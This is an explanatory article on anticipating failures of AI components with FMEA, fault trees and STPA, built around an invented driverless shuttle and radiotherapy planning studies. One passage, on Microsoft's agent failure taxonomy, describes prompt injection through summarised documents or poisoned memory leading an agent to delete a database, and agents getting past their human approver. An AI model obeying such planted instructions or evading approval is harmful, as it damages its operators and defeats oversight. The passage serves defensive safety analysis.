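# Anticipating the failure modes of AI components before deployment: the methods and their record

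## What can go wrong when an AI component sits inside a larger system

During design and testing, safety engineers analyse how a system's parts could fail and what the whole system would then do. An AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a pedestrian detector in a vehicle, a program that flags suspicious shadows on an X-ray, or a language model that issues commands to other software. Such a part rarely causes harm alone. A pedestrian detector only produces numbers, and an injury also requires a moving vehicle, brakes that are not applied and a person in the way. The analysis therefore has to include the system around the component.

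### A shuttle with one learned part

An invented example, a small electric shuttle with no driver aboard, makes the vocabulary concrete. It carries passengers along a public street between a railway station and a hospital at 15 km/h. A camera behind the windscreen feeds a pedestrian detector, which is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that its makers tuned on labelled photographs. Ten times a second, the detector outputs a list of boxes around people in the image, each with a score between 0 and 1. A lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, detects solid objects and how far away they are but does not identify them. The planner, an ordinary hand-written program, uses both outputs to set the speed and steering. It brakes for any solid object in the lane. It also slows the shuttle to 8 km/h when the detector reports a person at the kerb,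 because a person, unlike a post, may step out. A remote supervisor in a control room watches video from several shuttles and can stop any of them.

Engineers use "loss" to mean an outcome that nobody is willing to accept, which for the shuttle is an injured pedestrian or passenger. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions, such as the shuttle travelling too fast to stop short of someone about to enter its path. The hazard can recur on every trip for months without a loss because the people at the kerb happen to stay there, so an analyst who waits for injuries will learn about it late.

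A failure mode is a particular way a component can fail to do what the system needs. The detector, for example, may output no box for a person in view, a box a metre too far left, the right box half a second late, or a box around a shadow.

A missing box may result from a fault, which is a defect in hardware, code or data, such as a bad memory chip that corrupts the network's numbers, a programming error that mirrors the image, or a batch of training photographs with the wrong labels. A box may also be missing when nothing is broken. If the makers took most of their photographs at midday, the network may miss people against a low sun, and it will do so on every shuttle in the fleet while working exactly as designed. Such a limit of the design is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it (here the glare) is a triggering condition. A hardware self-test may find the bad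 chip, which a technician can then replace, but it won't find a functional insufficiency. The distinction is less clear in the training data, because a wrong label, which is a defect, can leave the same gap in what the network learned as a missing scene, which is a limit of the design.

How much a missing box matters depends on the rest of the shuttle. Suppose that the vehicle needs half a second to react and then loses 2.5 metres per second of speed every second (the figures are as invented as the shuttle). From a speed v, in metres per second, it stops within

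d = 0.5v + v² / (2 × 2.5)

metres, which comes to 5.6 metres at 15 km/h and 2.1 metres at 8 km/h. Now let the detector miss a woman standing in the middle of the lane, 20 metres ahead. The lidar reports a solid object, the planner brakes, and the shuttle stops with 14 metres to spare. Nobody on board notices the error. Then let the detector miss the same woman at the kerb. The lidar still reports a solid object, but outside the lane, so the planner treats her as it would a post and holds 15 km/h. If she steps out when the shuttle is 4 metres away, it strikes her at about 10 km/h, which can kill a frail person. With a correct box the shuttle would have approached at 8 km/h and stopped about halfway to her.

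The effects of other errors also depend on the circumstances. A miss that lasts a single frame delays the shuttle's response by about 40 centimetres of travel and usually has no other effect. A false alarm is safe on an empty street, but the sudden stop may also throw a standing passenger to the floor or leave the shuttle on a tram crossing. Even an accurate table of the detector's error rates therefore does not give the risk of riding in the shuttle or walking in front of it.

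The same terms apply to software systems. Suppose a company lets a language model run commands on its servers. One failure mode is that the model issues a deletion command with the wrong database name. With a permission check and a fresh backup, the error takes an afternoon at most to fix. Without them, it causes a long outage, which is a loss for that company.

### Why learned components are hard to analyse

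*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, describes how safety engineers' work changes when a component uses machine learning. The study presents a committee's judgement and relies more on examples than on measured failure rates, but it describes the difficulties in enough detail to apply them to the shuttle.

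A conventional component has a written specification, so an analyst can ask of each line what would happen if it did not hold. A learned component has training examples instead, and these are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar reading. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that an input lying between two training examples will get a response lying between theirs. Even this is hard to guarantee with some learning algorithms. Engineers can't simply write down the missing requirements, because a rule such as "report every pedestrian" would require them to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Mathematicians can prove some narrow properties of a network, such as that a small enough change to the pixels will not alter its answer, but these proofs do not scale to large networks, so engineers fall back on testing to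 verify them.

A detector's errors cluster in particular conditions, so testing settles less than it would if they fell at random. A worn relay, by contrast, sticks on one trip and not on the next, and a long enough trial gives its failure rate. Training normally minimises the average error, so it tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. A network may also come to depend on a coincidence. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. The error rate also changes when the mix of inputs changes, as often happens when a hospital with many veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

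Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 0.5% of people in ordinary light and 20% against a low sun, and 2% of encounters happen in low sun. The overall miss rate is 0.9%. In a winter month when 20% of encounters happen in low sun, the rate rises to 4.4%, even though the detector has not changed. The National Academies judge that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, largely because of this neglect of rare events.

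The detector's score can warn the planner that a detection may be wrong. At a score of 0.5, for example, the shuttle can slow down, move closer and take more images before it commits to an action. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 90% of all boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a person, for instance. The makers can check this on test data, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the data. Given something unfamiliar, a network can return a wrong answer with a score near 1, or no box at all for a real person, and the planner then gets no signal to slow down.

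Engineers can add a novelty detector, a program that raises an alarm when an input differs from the component's training data. This helps only partly, because networks tend to learn only the features that the training task required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a respect that never varied in the training data, the network will represent it as if it were familiar, and the detector won't raise an alarm. Engineers can measure how well the detector works only on novelties they already have. The National Academies point out that nobody can test before deployment the assumption that these resemble the novelties the component will meet in use. This is probably the most difficult problem for anyone who hopes to list an AI component's failures in advance.

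Adding a second component may not solve the problem, because both may fail together. Suppose the shuttle may run only in clear weather, and a learned program checks for fog using the pedestrian detector's camera. The National Academies discuss this kind of check, which determines whether a vehicle is operating in the conditions it was designed for, and warn that a check built on a learned component will make errors of its own. In the shuttle, a smear on the lens could impair the fog check and the pedestrian detector at the same time. Two networks trained on the same photographs are also likely to have the same gaps. If a detector and its backup each independently miss one person in a thousand, both will miss the same person one time in a million. Engineers call a condition that can make both fail, such as glare, a common cause. If one common cause accounts for nearly all the misses of both,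 the rate stays close to one in a thousand.

### Where the methods came from

None of the main methods was originally designed for learned components. The US military set out failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists each component's failure modes and traces their effects up through the system, in a 1949 procedure, MIL-P-1629. NASA contractors were using variants of it by the early 1960s, and carmakers adopted it in the 1970s. In 1962, H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree, a diagram that breaks one unwanted event down into the combinations of causes that would produce it, for a US Air Force study of the Minuteman missile's launch controls. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation put the chance of a successful Moon mission so low that NASA turned away from quantitative risk analysis and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss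 of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the 2000s, Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for control actions that are unsafe in some context. They designed it for systems in which accidents can happen although no part has broken, so it fits the detector in the low sun better than the older methods, which focus on broken parts.

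### Who has to do the analysis

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate road vehicle standards for faults and functional insufficiencies. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems but excludes the systems' nominal performance. It would cover the shuttle's bad memory chip but not the failure to detect people against the sun. The 2018 edition is current, and a twelve-week ballot on a draft successor to the hardware part is due to open on 14 October 2026.

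The low sun falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes cyberattacks and the faults covered by ISO 26262. It includes remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, where this can lead to a hazard, so the analysis also includes the shuttle's supervisor. The first edition is still current, and ISO began a study of a working draft for its successor on 3 July 2026.

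ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI elements in vehicles and covers outputs that are not good enough, as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since 10 February 2026. All of these documents concern vehicles in series production, so they would not cover a one-off prototype of the shuttle. They are not laws, but a standard binds a manufacturer where a statute, an approval authority or a customer's contract requires it.

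Medical device makers work to ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). *Newly Revised ISO Standard Will Help Device Manufacturers Address Risk Management* (Brennan, 2019) reported that the 2019 edition replaced the 2007 one and introduced a definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a concept that also appears in ISO 21448.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires risk analysis for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires a risk management system that runs through the product's whole life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The product must be tested before it reaches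 the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has already set. After the sale, the provider gathers data and adds risks that emerge only in use to the analysis.

These duties do not apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, chiefly because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, but only under the product laws in Section A of the Act's first annex, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 9 does not apply directly to products under Section B, and Regulation 2026/1744 has just moved machinery into that section.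 A manufacturer therefore has to check the annex to find out whether the article binds it. Where the article applies, it prescribes no particular method, so the provider may use FMEA, a fault tree, STPA or its own procedure.

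## Listing failures from the component upwards: failure modes and effects analysis

In an FMEA, analysts work upwards from the component and record the results in a table that can run to hundreds of rows. When the component is learned, it is harder to make sure that the table has the rows it needs and to find numbers to put in them.

### Filling in the table

The first entry is the component's function, and it has to be specific, because "detects pedestrians" doesn't define what counts as a failure. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, adapt a car-industry FMEA handbook to systems containing AI. They repeat a practitioners' rule of thumb that engineers should measure a failure mode in the same unit as the function. For the shuttle, the team might therefore write that the detector must put a box on every person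 within 30 metres, no more than 30 centimetres out of place, within a tenth of a second of the image, and with a score that matches how often boxes with that score are right. This is not a full specification, but each clause yields at least one failure mode.

For each failure mode, the team looks for causes and traces effects, first on the planner, then on the shuttle, then on the people around it. A failure mode at one level becomes a cause at a higher level. For example, a missing box is a failure mode in the detector's table, but in the table for the whole vehicle it is a cause of another failure mode, in which the shuttle does not slow down for a person at the kerb.

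Three scores follow, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) rates the harm, occurrence (O) rates how often the failure arises from that cause, and detectability (D) rates how likely it is to go unnoticed. Despite the name, a higher detectability score means the failure is harder to detect, and 10 means that almost nobody would notice it. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000. The six rows below are an example for the shuttle, and both the vehicle and the scores are invented.

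| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Present safeguard | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a person at the kerb | Low sun, rare in the training photographs | Planner holds 15 km/h and may hit her if she steps out | Remote supervisor, who watches several shuttles | 9 | 6 | 8 | 432 |
| Reports a person who is not there | Shadow or poster | Sudden stop; a standing passenger may fall | Trip log records hard braking | 6 | 7 | 3 | 126 |
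| Puts the box a metre too far from the road | Camera knocked out of line | Planner judges the person clear of the kerb and does not slow | Daily camera check | 9 | 3 | 5 | 135 |
| Answers half a second late | Overheated processor | Shuttle travels 2.1 metres further before it slows | Timer raises an alarm | 7 | 4 | 2 | 56 |
| Changes its label from frame to frame | Person half hidden by a parked bicycle | Planner starts and stops braking, and arrives too fast | Planner averages a few frames | 7 | 6 | 4 | 168 |
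| Gives a wrong box a score near 1 | Makers calibrated the scores in dry weather only | Planner skips its second look | None | 9 | 4 | 9 | 324 |

The scores in the first row cover only one cause of the missing box. A bad memory chip can also remove the box, and it needs its own row. Severity is still 9, but such chips are rare and the self-test finds most of them, so a team might score occurrence and detectability at 2 each, for an RPN of 36. The same failure therefore ranks first or last in the table, depending on its cause.

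The wrongly confident score would injure nobody by itself, but it stops the planner from rechecking the detection as it does doubtful ones, and that check might have corrected the misplaced box. An FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so the table doesn't show that these two failures are worse together. The team has to notice the combination and add a row for it, or draw a fault tree.

Suppose the team next decides to act on every row above 125, which excludes only the late answer. For the missed person, it changes the planner so that the shuttle slows to 8 km/h for any upright object of human size at the kerb, whether person or post. A miss would now do little harm, so the team lowers severity to 3, and the RPN drops to 144. It then adds photographs taken against the sun, retrains the network and lowers occurrence to 4, which gives an RPN of 96. The stopping distances justify the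 first reduction, but the team can only hope the second is right until somebody measures the miss rate again, which the method does not require. The shuttle will also slow down for posts now, and the team should check what effect that has near the tram crossing.

### Lists of failure modes for AI

This procedure does not guarantee that the six rows are the right ones. Teams therefore use prompt lists, and several authors have written such lists for AI.

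Campean and colleagues start from a 2019 handbook by the American and German car-industry associations, AIAG and VDA, which lists seven types of function failure. A function can be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. Campean and colleagues add an eighth type, early, and relate the types to the kind of output. Their example is a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs. The speed limit is a category, so it can be wrong but not excessive, while the distance to the sign is a quantity and can be too large. The system can read the limit correctly but get the distance wrong, so each output needs its own rows in the analysis table.

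This list produces five of the shuttle's six rows almost mechanically. It produces the sixth, the wrongly confident score, only if the team has written the score into the function as an output with its own requirement, so that a score that is too high counts as excessive. Campean and colleagues drop "degraded" when the output is a category, because they consider a degraded label simply a wrong one. That is true of a single label, but the share of correct labels can still decline over months as the street changes, and a team that drops "degraded" may forget to ask about that decline. The paper demonstrates the list on one feature at the concept stage and does not compare the resulting rows with failures on the road.

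All eight types presuppose that something has failed. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, drop that assumption. They classify outputs by whether they are accurate and whether their makers expected them from validation, which gives four ways of contributing to a hazard:

- *Expected and accurate.* A lane-keeping system measures its distance correctly, but from old lane markings that roadworkers have removed.
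- *Expected with error.* Small errors in the sensors add up until the lane boundary seems farther away than it is.
- *Unexpected and accurate.* A drone learned by trial and reward that banking left avoids collisions. It banks left before an oncoming aircraft although the rules of the air require both to bank right.
- *Unexpected with error.* A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background.

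The list's main contribution is the cases in which the component is accurate, because an analyst who asks only how the component could fail will miss them. The shuttle also has such a case, in which the detector correctly reports a person waiting beside the tram line and the planner slows down on the rails in response.

The two categories for unexpected outputs are harder to use, because an output is no longer unexpected once an analyst has written it into the table. They mostly serve as a reminder to include safeguards that don't depend on predicting the failure. Smith and colleagues therefore rely more on run-time monitors and fallbacks for the unexpected cases, and more on training data and testing for the expected ones. They intend their scheme to accompany an FMEA and do not claim that it is complete.

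Neither list covers in much detail how the component was made. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies the process FMEA, a variant from manufacturing whose rows are steps of work instead of parts. It divides the building of a model into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and gives failures and remedies for each. For example, late data collection can leave a network trained on the wrong season, and a test set derived from the training data gives false assurance. The shuttle misses the person because nobody asked, in the first step, for photographs taken against a low sun. One such lapse can cause the failures in several rows, but a table organised by component doesn't show that they share a cause.

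The ML FMEA does not trace how a poor model affects a vehicle, so it cannot replace the component's table. Some of its remedies are also not well matched to the failures they address. For poorly chosen input features, for example, Schmitt and colleagues recommend keeping records of the transformations, which helps someone find the mistake later but does not prevent it. They leave demonstrating the method's benefits to future work.

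Software agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by calling tools, add a further difficulty because some people want them to fail. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, carried out an FMEA of existing and foreseeable agents. Bryan, Severi and colleagues report it in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. The team drew on its own attacks, reviews by other departments and interviews with outside developers, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The taxonomy lists 27 failure modes, sorted by whether they concern security or safety and whether they are new with agents or already known from other AI.

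In the previous section's example, a company lets a language model run commands on its servers. The model may delete the wrong database because it misreads an instruction, or because an outsider hid an instruction in a document it was asked to summarise or got one stored in its memory weeks earlier. The effect is the same, but an occurrence score based on ordinary test data means little for an attack, since an attacker looks for an input that works and then repeats it. The taxonomy also covers harms that the engineering lists lack, such as an organisation losing knowledge because agents have taken over its work. It does not cover errors such as a box a metre out of place, and Bryan and colleagues omit failures that agents merely inherit from the underlying model.

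Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories to this list after twelve months of attacks on deployed agents. The attacks confirmed some of the list's predictions, falsified others and exposed failures that nobody had anticipated. The 2025 list included getting past the human who is supposed to approve an agent's actions, and this proved the most consistently exploitable weakness. The list essentially omitted attacks through what an agent sees on a screen, partly because agents that operate screens moved from research into products only after it was written. Microsoft is assessing its own list here, and the announcement does not identify the falsified predictions. Even so, a list by specialists with access to real systems needed this much revision within about a year, so a team that adopts any such list should plan to revise it.

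### The Radiation Planning Assistant

Two FMEAs of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a radiotherapy planner developed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, show what the method yields on a real product. The planner uses a patient's CT scan and a doctor's prescription to outline the anatomy and work out the radiation beams. Clinic staff review the plan before treatment.

Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, analysed an early version for one treatment of cervical cancer. That version relied on hand-designed algorithms and on matching each new scan to scans already outlined, so the results concern automation more than machine learning. A team of three physicists and a radiation oncologist mapped the process in 30 steps, and the physicists then identified 68 failure modes with 113 causes.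 Six physicists from South Africa and Botswana, where clinics were prospective users, compared the list with their own practice and found no substantial discrepancies. The original three physicists then scored each cause by consensus.

Kisling and colleagues scored the planner first with only a clinic's usual checks, and then with a quality-assurance programme made for the planner. The programme includes prompts for the human reviewers and a second, independent calculation of key results. Four of the highest-scoring rows show what the programme changed.

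| Failure mode and cause | O | S | D before | RPN before | D after | RPN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner misplaces the point on which the beams converge, because of stray markers on the scan | 7 | 9 | 8 | 504 | 5 | 315 |
| Algorithm misplaces the jaws that shape the beam | 10 | 7 | 6 | 420 | 4 | 280 |
| Doctor does not review the plan fully | 3 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 10 | 300 |
| Staff leave the prescription at its default value | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 | 7 | 252 |

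Only the detectability scores changed. The group agreed on whether each check was very, moderately or somewhat effective against a failure, assumed that 20%, 50% or 80% of those failures, respectively, would still go undetected, and converted the result back into a score. The mean RPN fell from 91 to 68, a drop calculated from these assumptions rather than from a count of errors the checks had caught.

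The occurrence scores are better supported, at least for the algorithms. Kisling and colleagues had run the planner on about 500 patient scans, and they gave a failure that appeared twice a 6, for a rate below 0.5%. They estimated the scores for failures that never appeared. Those estimates are uncertain, because 500 scans without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 0.6%, which is above the band for a 6.

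For the second, larger analysis, *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021) brought together physicists, therapists, treatment planners, doctors, quality specialists and the tool's developers for twenty 90-minute meetings. They found 290 failure modes, of which 164 also occur in manual planning and 126 arise only with the automated tool. A team reusing a list from manual planning would therefore have missed more than two-fifths of them. The largest group concerned editing, reviewing and uploading the outlines, according to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*.

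The highest RPN was 486 and the mean was 56.3. The ten highest-ranked failures stemmed from software errors, operator errors and automation bias, which is users' tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. The team set a threshold of 125 and acted on the 21 failure modes above it. It removed unnecessary inputs from the user interface and changed the training to stress reviewing automated output. After the team rescored the failure modes, the highest RPN was 288 and the mean was 33.7.

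Nealon and colleagues conclude that FMEA is an effective way to reduce risk for automated planning tools, but their figures show only that the analysts judged errors to have become rarer, milder or easier to spot. Training that stresses review, for example, lowers the RPN as soon as the team believes the training works. The team included the developers, and Varian Medical Systems, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, partly funded the study. Even on the team's own scale, at least one failure mode remained at more than twice the threshold. Testing whether reviewers catch the errors requires showing them plans that contain some, as *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* does with a prototype of the same planner.

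The concern about reviewers extends beyond Houston. De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, asked eight European centres to score a hypothetical workflow that ran automatically up to a final manual review. The centres rated that review and the automatic outlining of anatomy as the riskiest steps. The failures they scored highest were inadequate review, use of the system outside its intended purpose and breaches of protocol while preparing patients. They considered the risk from the technical parts of the workflow low, and worried more that staff would fail to recognise the automation's errors and would lose the skill to do so over time.

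All three analyses ranked human errors high, but the scores are not enough to show that people are the weak point and the software is sound. Human errors may rank high partly because they are easier to imagine. Clinicians have watched colleagues skip a check, but few can picture the unusual anatomy that would make a network confidently draw a wrong outline. The eight centres were also judging a workflow that did not exist. The analyses do justify putting effort into the review step, which all three marked as a place where an error could pass through to the patient.

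### What is wrong with the risk priority number

The RPN is a poor way to rank failure modes. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined it after two hospital teams in England had each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, a process without any AI. The three scales are ordinal, which means they put things in order without fixing the distance between them. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as twice as bad.

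The hospital teams' occurrence scale shows how far this can distort a comparison. A score of 5 meant a failure once every six months, 8 meant at least once a month, and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 makes a failure about six times as frequent but raises the RPN by only 60%. Going from 8 to 9 makes it roughly eight times as frequent but raises the RPN by only 12.5%.

Two very different failures can also receive the same number. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, a failure with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detectability 8 has an RPN of

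3 × 8 × 8 = 192,

and one with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detectability 8 has

8 × 3 × 8 = 192.

The first is a frequent nuisance and the second a rare but serious injury. Raising severity by one point in each brings the nuisance to 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and the injury to 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, because the extra point adds the product of the other two scores, which is 64 for the nuisance and 24 for the injury. The formula therefore gives more weight to a small worsening of a common nuisance than to the same worsening of an already serious injury.

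Shebl and colleagues also describe other defects, drawn from earlier work by Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs. The highest is 1,000, followed by 900, 810 and 800, so equal differences between RPNs do not represent equal changes in anything. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each result from 24 combinations of scores. Comparing two RPNs properly would also require a team to state how much a point on one scale is worth on another, such as how much extra severity it would accept for better detection, but the formula fixes these trade-offs without any discussion.

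When a team acts only on RPNs above a cut-off, these defects affect which failures it addresses. With a cut-off of 125, a failure that could kill (severity 10) but scores 3 for occurrence and 4 for detectability has an RPN of 120 and gets no action, while the shuttle's false alarm gets action because its RPN is 126. If one person had argued the false alarm's occurrence score down from 7 to 6, its RPN would have been 108, also below the cut-off. The radiotherapy planner's mean RPNs have the same defects, so a drop from 56.3 to 33.7 does not show that risk fell by 40%.

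### The case for scoring, and the alternatives

Practitioners who know these objections still score failure modes, and their best reason is that the exercise helps people from different specialties discuss and understand a process together. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy*, an FMEA of a new way of adjusting radiotherapy each day, credits the exercise with an open discussion across specialties, in which people who had not designed the workflow brought a fresh view. It also argues that no method of risk analysis is perfect and that performing one at all matters more. Shebl and colleagues, despite their criticism, find FMEA useful for helping a mixed group map and understand a process, but they advise hospitals not to set priorities by its results alone.

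How much of this benefit a team gets depends on how it scores. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), seven people at a British cancer centre scored the failures of a routine lung radiotherapy service independently and then agreed on final scores at a meeting. If the shuttle's software engineer gives the missed person a 3 for detectability and the supervisor gives it an 8, the engineer probably assumes that somebody is always watching the video, while the supervisor knows that she has several other shuttles on her screens. The disagreement is more useful than the average of the two scores, but a group that scores aloud from the start may never discover it.

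This defence applies to the conversation, but not to a published claim that a lower RPN means a safer product, and a team can have the same conversation using a less misleading ranking. The simplest correction is to look at severity separately. Alongside the RPNs, Kisling and colleagues reviewed all 22 entries with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever their other scores. The 2019 car-industry handbook replaced the RPN with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which the team looks up in a table that weighs severity first, then occurrence, then detection. The table also reflects a judgement, but one that is open to inspection and was made before anyone knew which failure would fall in which cell.

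Some radiotherapy teams use a risk matrix, a grid of severity against occurrence in which each cell has an agreed response. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, a review of eleven earlier analyses, likewise compares failure modes by those two scores. Dropping detectability removes the score that is easiest to improve on paper, as the planner's quality-assurance programme showed. But safeguards that work then get no credit, so the team has to record them elsewhere. *Bringing online adaptive radiotherapy to a standard C-arm linac* reports using Healthcare FMEA, a variant that multiplies severity and probability on four-point scales and then applies a decision tree, with questions such as whether an effective control already exists. This variant still multiplies ordinal scores, but less depends on the product because the decision tree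 follows it.

None of these schemes improves the information that goes into the scores. To address that problem, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, linked a hospital's incident reports to its FMEA database to find out whether the reports could supply real error rates for 23 failure modes that the team had already identified. This approach needs a system already in use, so the occurrence scores in the shuttle's first table would still have to come from bench tests, experience with similar vehicles and, where neither provides evidence, guesses that the team should mark as guesses.

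## Tracing causes from the loss downwards: fault trees and STPA

Fault trees and STPA start from the harm and work down to its causes, the opposite direction from an FMEA. Because analysts look for everything that could bring about one unwanted outcome, they find combinations of causes early.

### A fault tree for the shuttle

Suppose that, in the shuttle's first design, the planner brakes if either the lidar or the detector reports someone in the lane. The event at the top of the tree is "the shuttle does not brake for a person in its path". Below each event, the analyst writes its immediate causes and joins them with a gate. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, and under an AND gate all of them must occur together.

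- The shuttle does not brake for a person in its path. OR:
  - The brakes do not act on a command. OR:
    - The brake fluid has leaked out.
    - The cable that carries the command has broken.
  - The brakes get no command. AND:
    - The planner gives none. OR:
      - The planner's program has frozen.
      - Neither sensor reports the person. AND:
        - The detector outputs no box.
        - The lidar reports no object.
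    - The supervisor gives none. OR:
      - She is watching another shuttle.
      - Her video link is down.

The analyst stops at seven basic events, which this tree does not break down further, and then looks for the smallest combinations of them that produce the top event. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. Each OR gate adds alternatives to the list and each AND gate makes the combinations longer. Here there are six:

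- the leak alone
- the broken cable alone
- the frozen program, while the supervisor is watching another shuttle
- the frozen program, while her video link is down
- no box and no lidar report, while she is watching another shuttle
- no box and no lidar report, while her video link is down

An analyst who knows how often each basic event occurs can calculate how often the top event will occur, but the list is useful without numbers. Either the leak or the broken cable is enough to cause the top event, because the supervisor's stop command uses the same cable and brakes as the planner's. With a second brake circuit, the leak would cause the event only if that circuit failed too. The detector came first in the FMEA table because it can miss a person at the kerb, but it can cause this event only if two other things also go wrong.

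That last result holds only if the other two are separate events. Dense fog can hide a person from the camera, scatter the lidar's pulses and leave the supervisor with a grey screen. The tree shows that fog alone is a minimal cut set only if the analyst thinks to list it as a possible cause under all three branches.

The wording of the top event also limits what the tree can contain. This tree leaves out the woman in the earlier example, who steps off the kerb too close to the shuttle for it to stop, because the shuttle did brake. An analyst can draw a second tree for "the shuttle brakes too late", but only after recognising late braking as a separate way to hurt someone.

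### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object more broadly to fault trees. A tree represents an accident as chains of events joined by AND and OR, and the usual remedy is to break a chain by making some part more reliable or adding a barrier. In their view, many accidents in systems full of software happen without any part breaking. For example, the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines on touchdown, which sensitive sensors in its legs detected. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors. Engineers could have expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

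STPA describes such an accident as a loss of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, gives commands to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. It chooses each command using its process model, which is its current representation of the state of the process. Thomas (2024) explains the lander's crash in these terms. Vibration produced a touchdown signal, which made the computer's process model show the craft on the ground. The computer then shut down the engines, which would have been the right command if the craft had landed.

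The first of the four steps is to write down the losses and hazards. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), a tutorial by Google staff, advises keeping causes and low-level details out of the losses. For the shuttle, two losses are enough: an injury to someone on the street and an injury to a passenger. Three hazards can lead to them. The shuttle may be going too fast to stop short of a person in or about to enter its path, it may slow so sharply that standing passengers fall, or it may be stopped on the tram crossing when a tram comes.

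In the second step the team draws the control structure, with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. The supervisor is above the planner and can send it two commands, "stop" and "proceed". The second is a new assumption, and tells the planner to drive on when it has stopped for something harmless, such as a paper bag. The planner commands the motor, steering and brakes. It receives the lidar's reports, the detector's boxes and the measured speed as feedback, while the supervisor receives video. The drawing already exposes a weakness, because the supervisor sees the street but not what the planner has recognised in it, so she can't tell that it has mistaken a woman for a post.

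In the third step, the analyst identifies the contexts in which each command would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the planner's braking command illustrates each one.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not brake from 15 km/h to 8 km/h when a person at the kerb may step out | Too fast to stop |
| Given wrongly | The planner brakes hard when the lane is clear and passengers are standing | Passengers fall |
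| Too late | At 15 km/h, the planner starts to brake when the person is less than 5.6 metres ahead | Too fast to stop |
| Stopped too soon | The planner releases the brakes while a person is still in the lane | Too fast to stop |

The third row covers the woman the fault tree left out. The team can also turn each row into a requirement by reversing it, so the last row becomes "the planner must not release the brakes while a person is in the lane". The table does not depend on how the planner works inside, so a team can fill it in before anyone has written the program.

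The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, the reasons why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct command might have no effect. Google, in an article on why its reliability engineers adopted STPA, sorts them by four places in the loop. For the person at the kerb, these could give:

- *The controller.* The detector reports her briefly between two parked vans, and the planner, which averages several frames to suppress flicker, discards the report.
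- *The feedback.* The detector outputs no box against the low sun, and the planner treats her as a post.
- *The path of the command.* The planner orders the shuttle to slow down, but heavy traffic on the vehicle's internal network delays the order.
- *The controlled process.* The brakes act at once, and the wheels slide on wet leaves.

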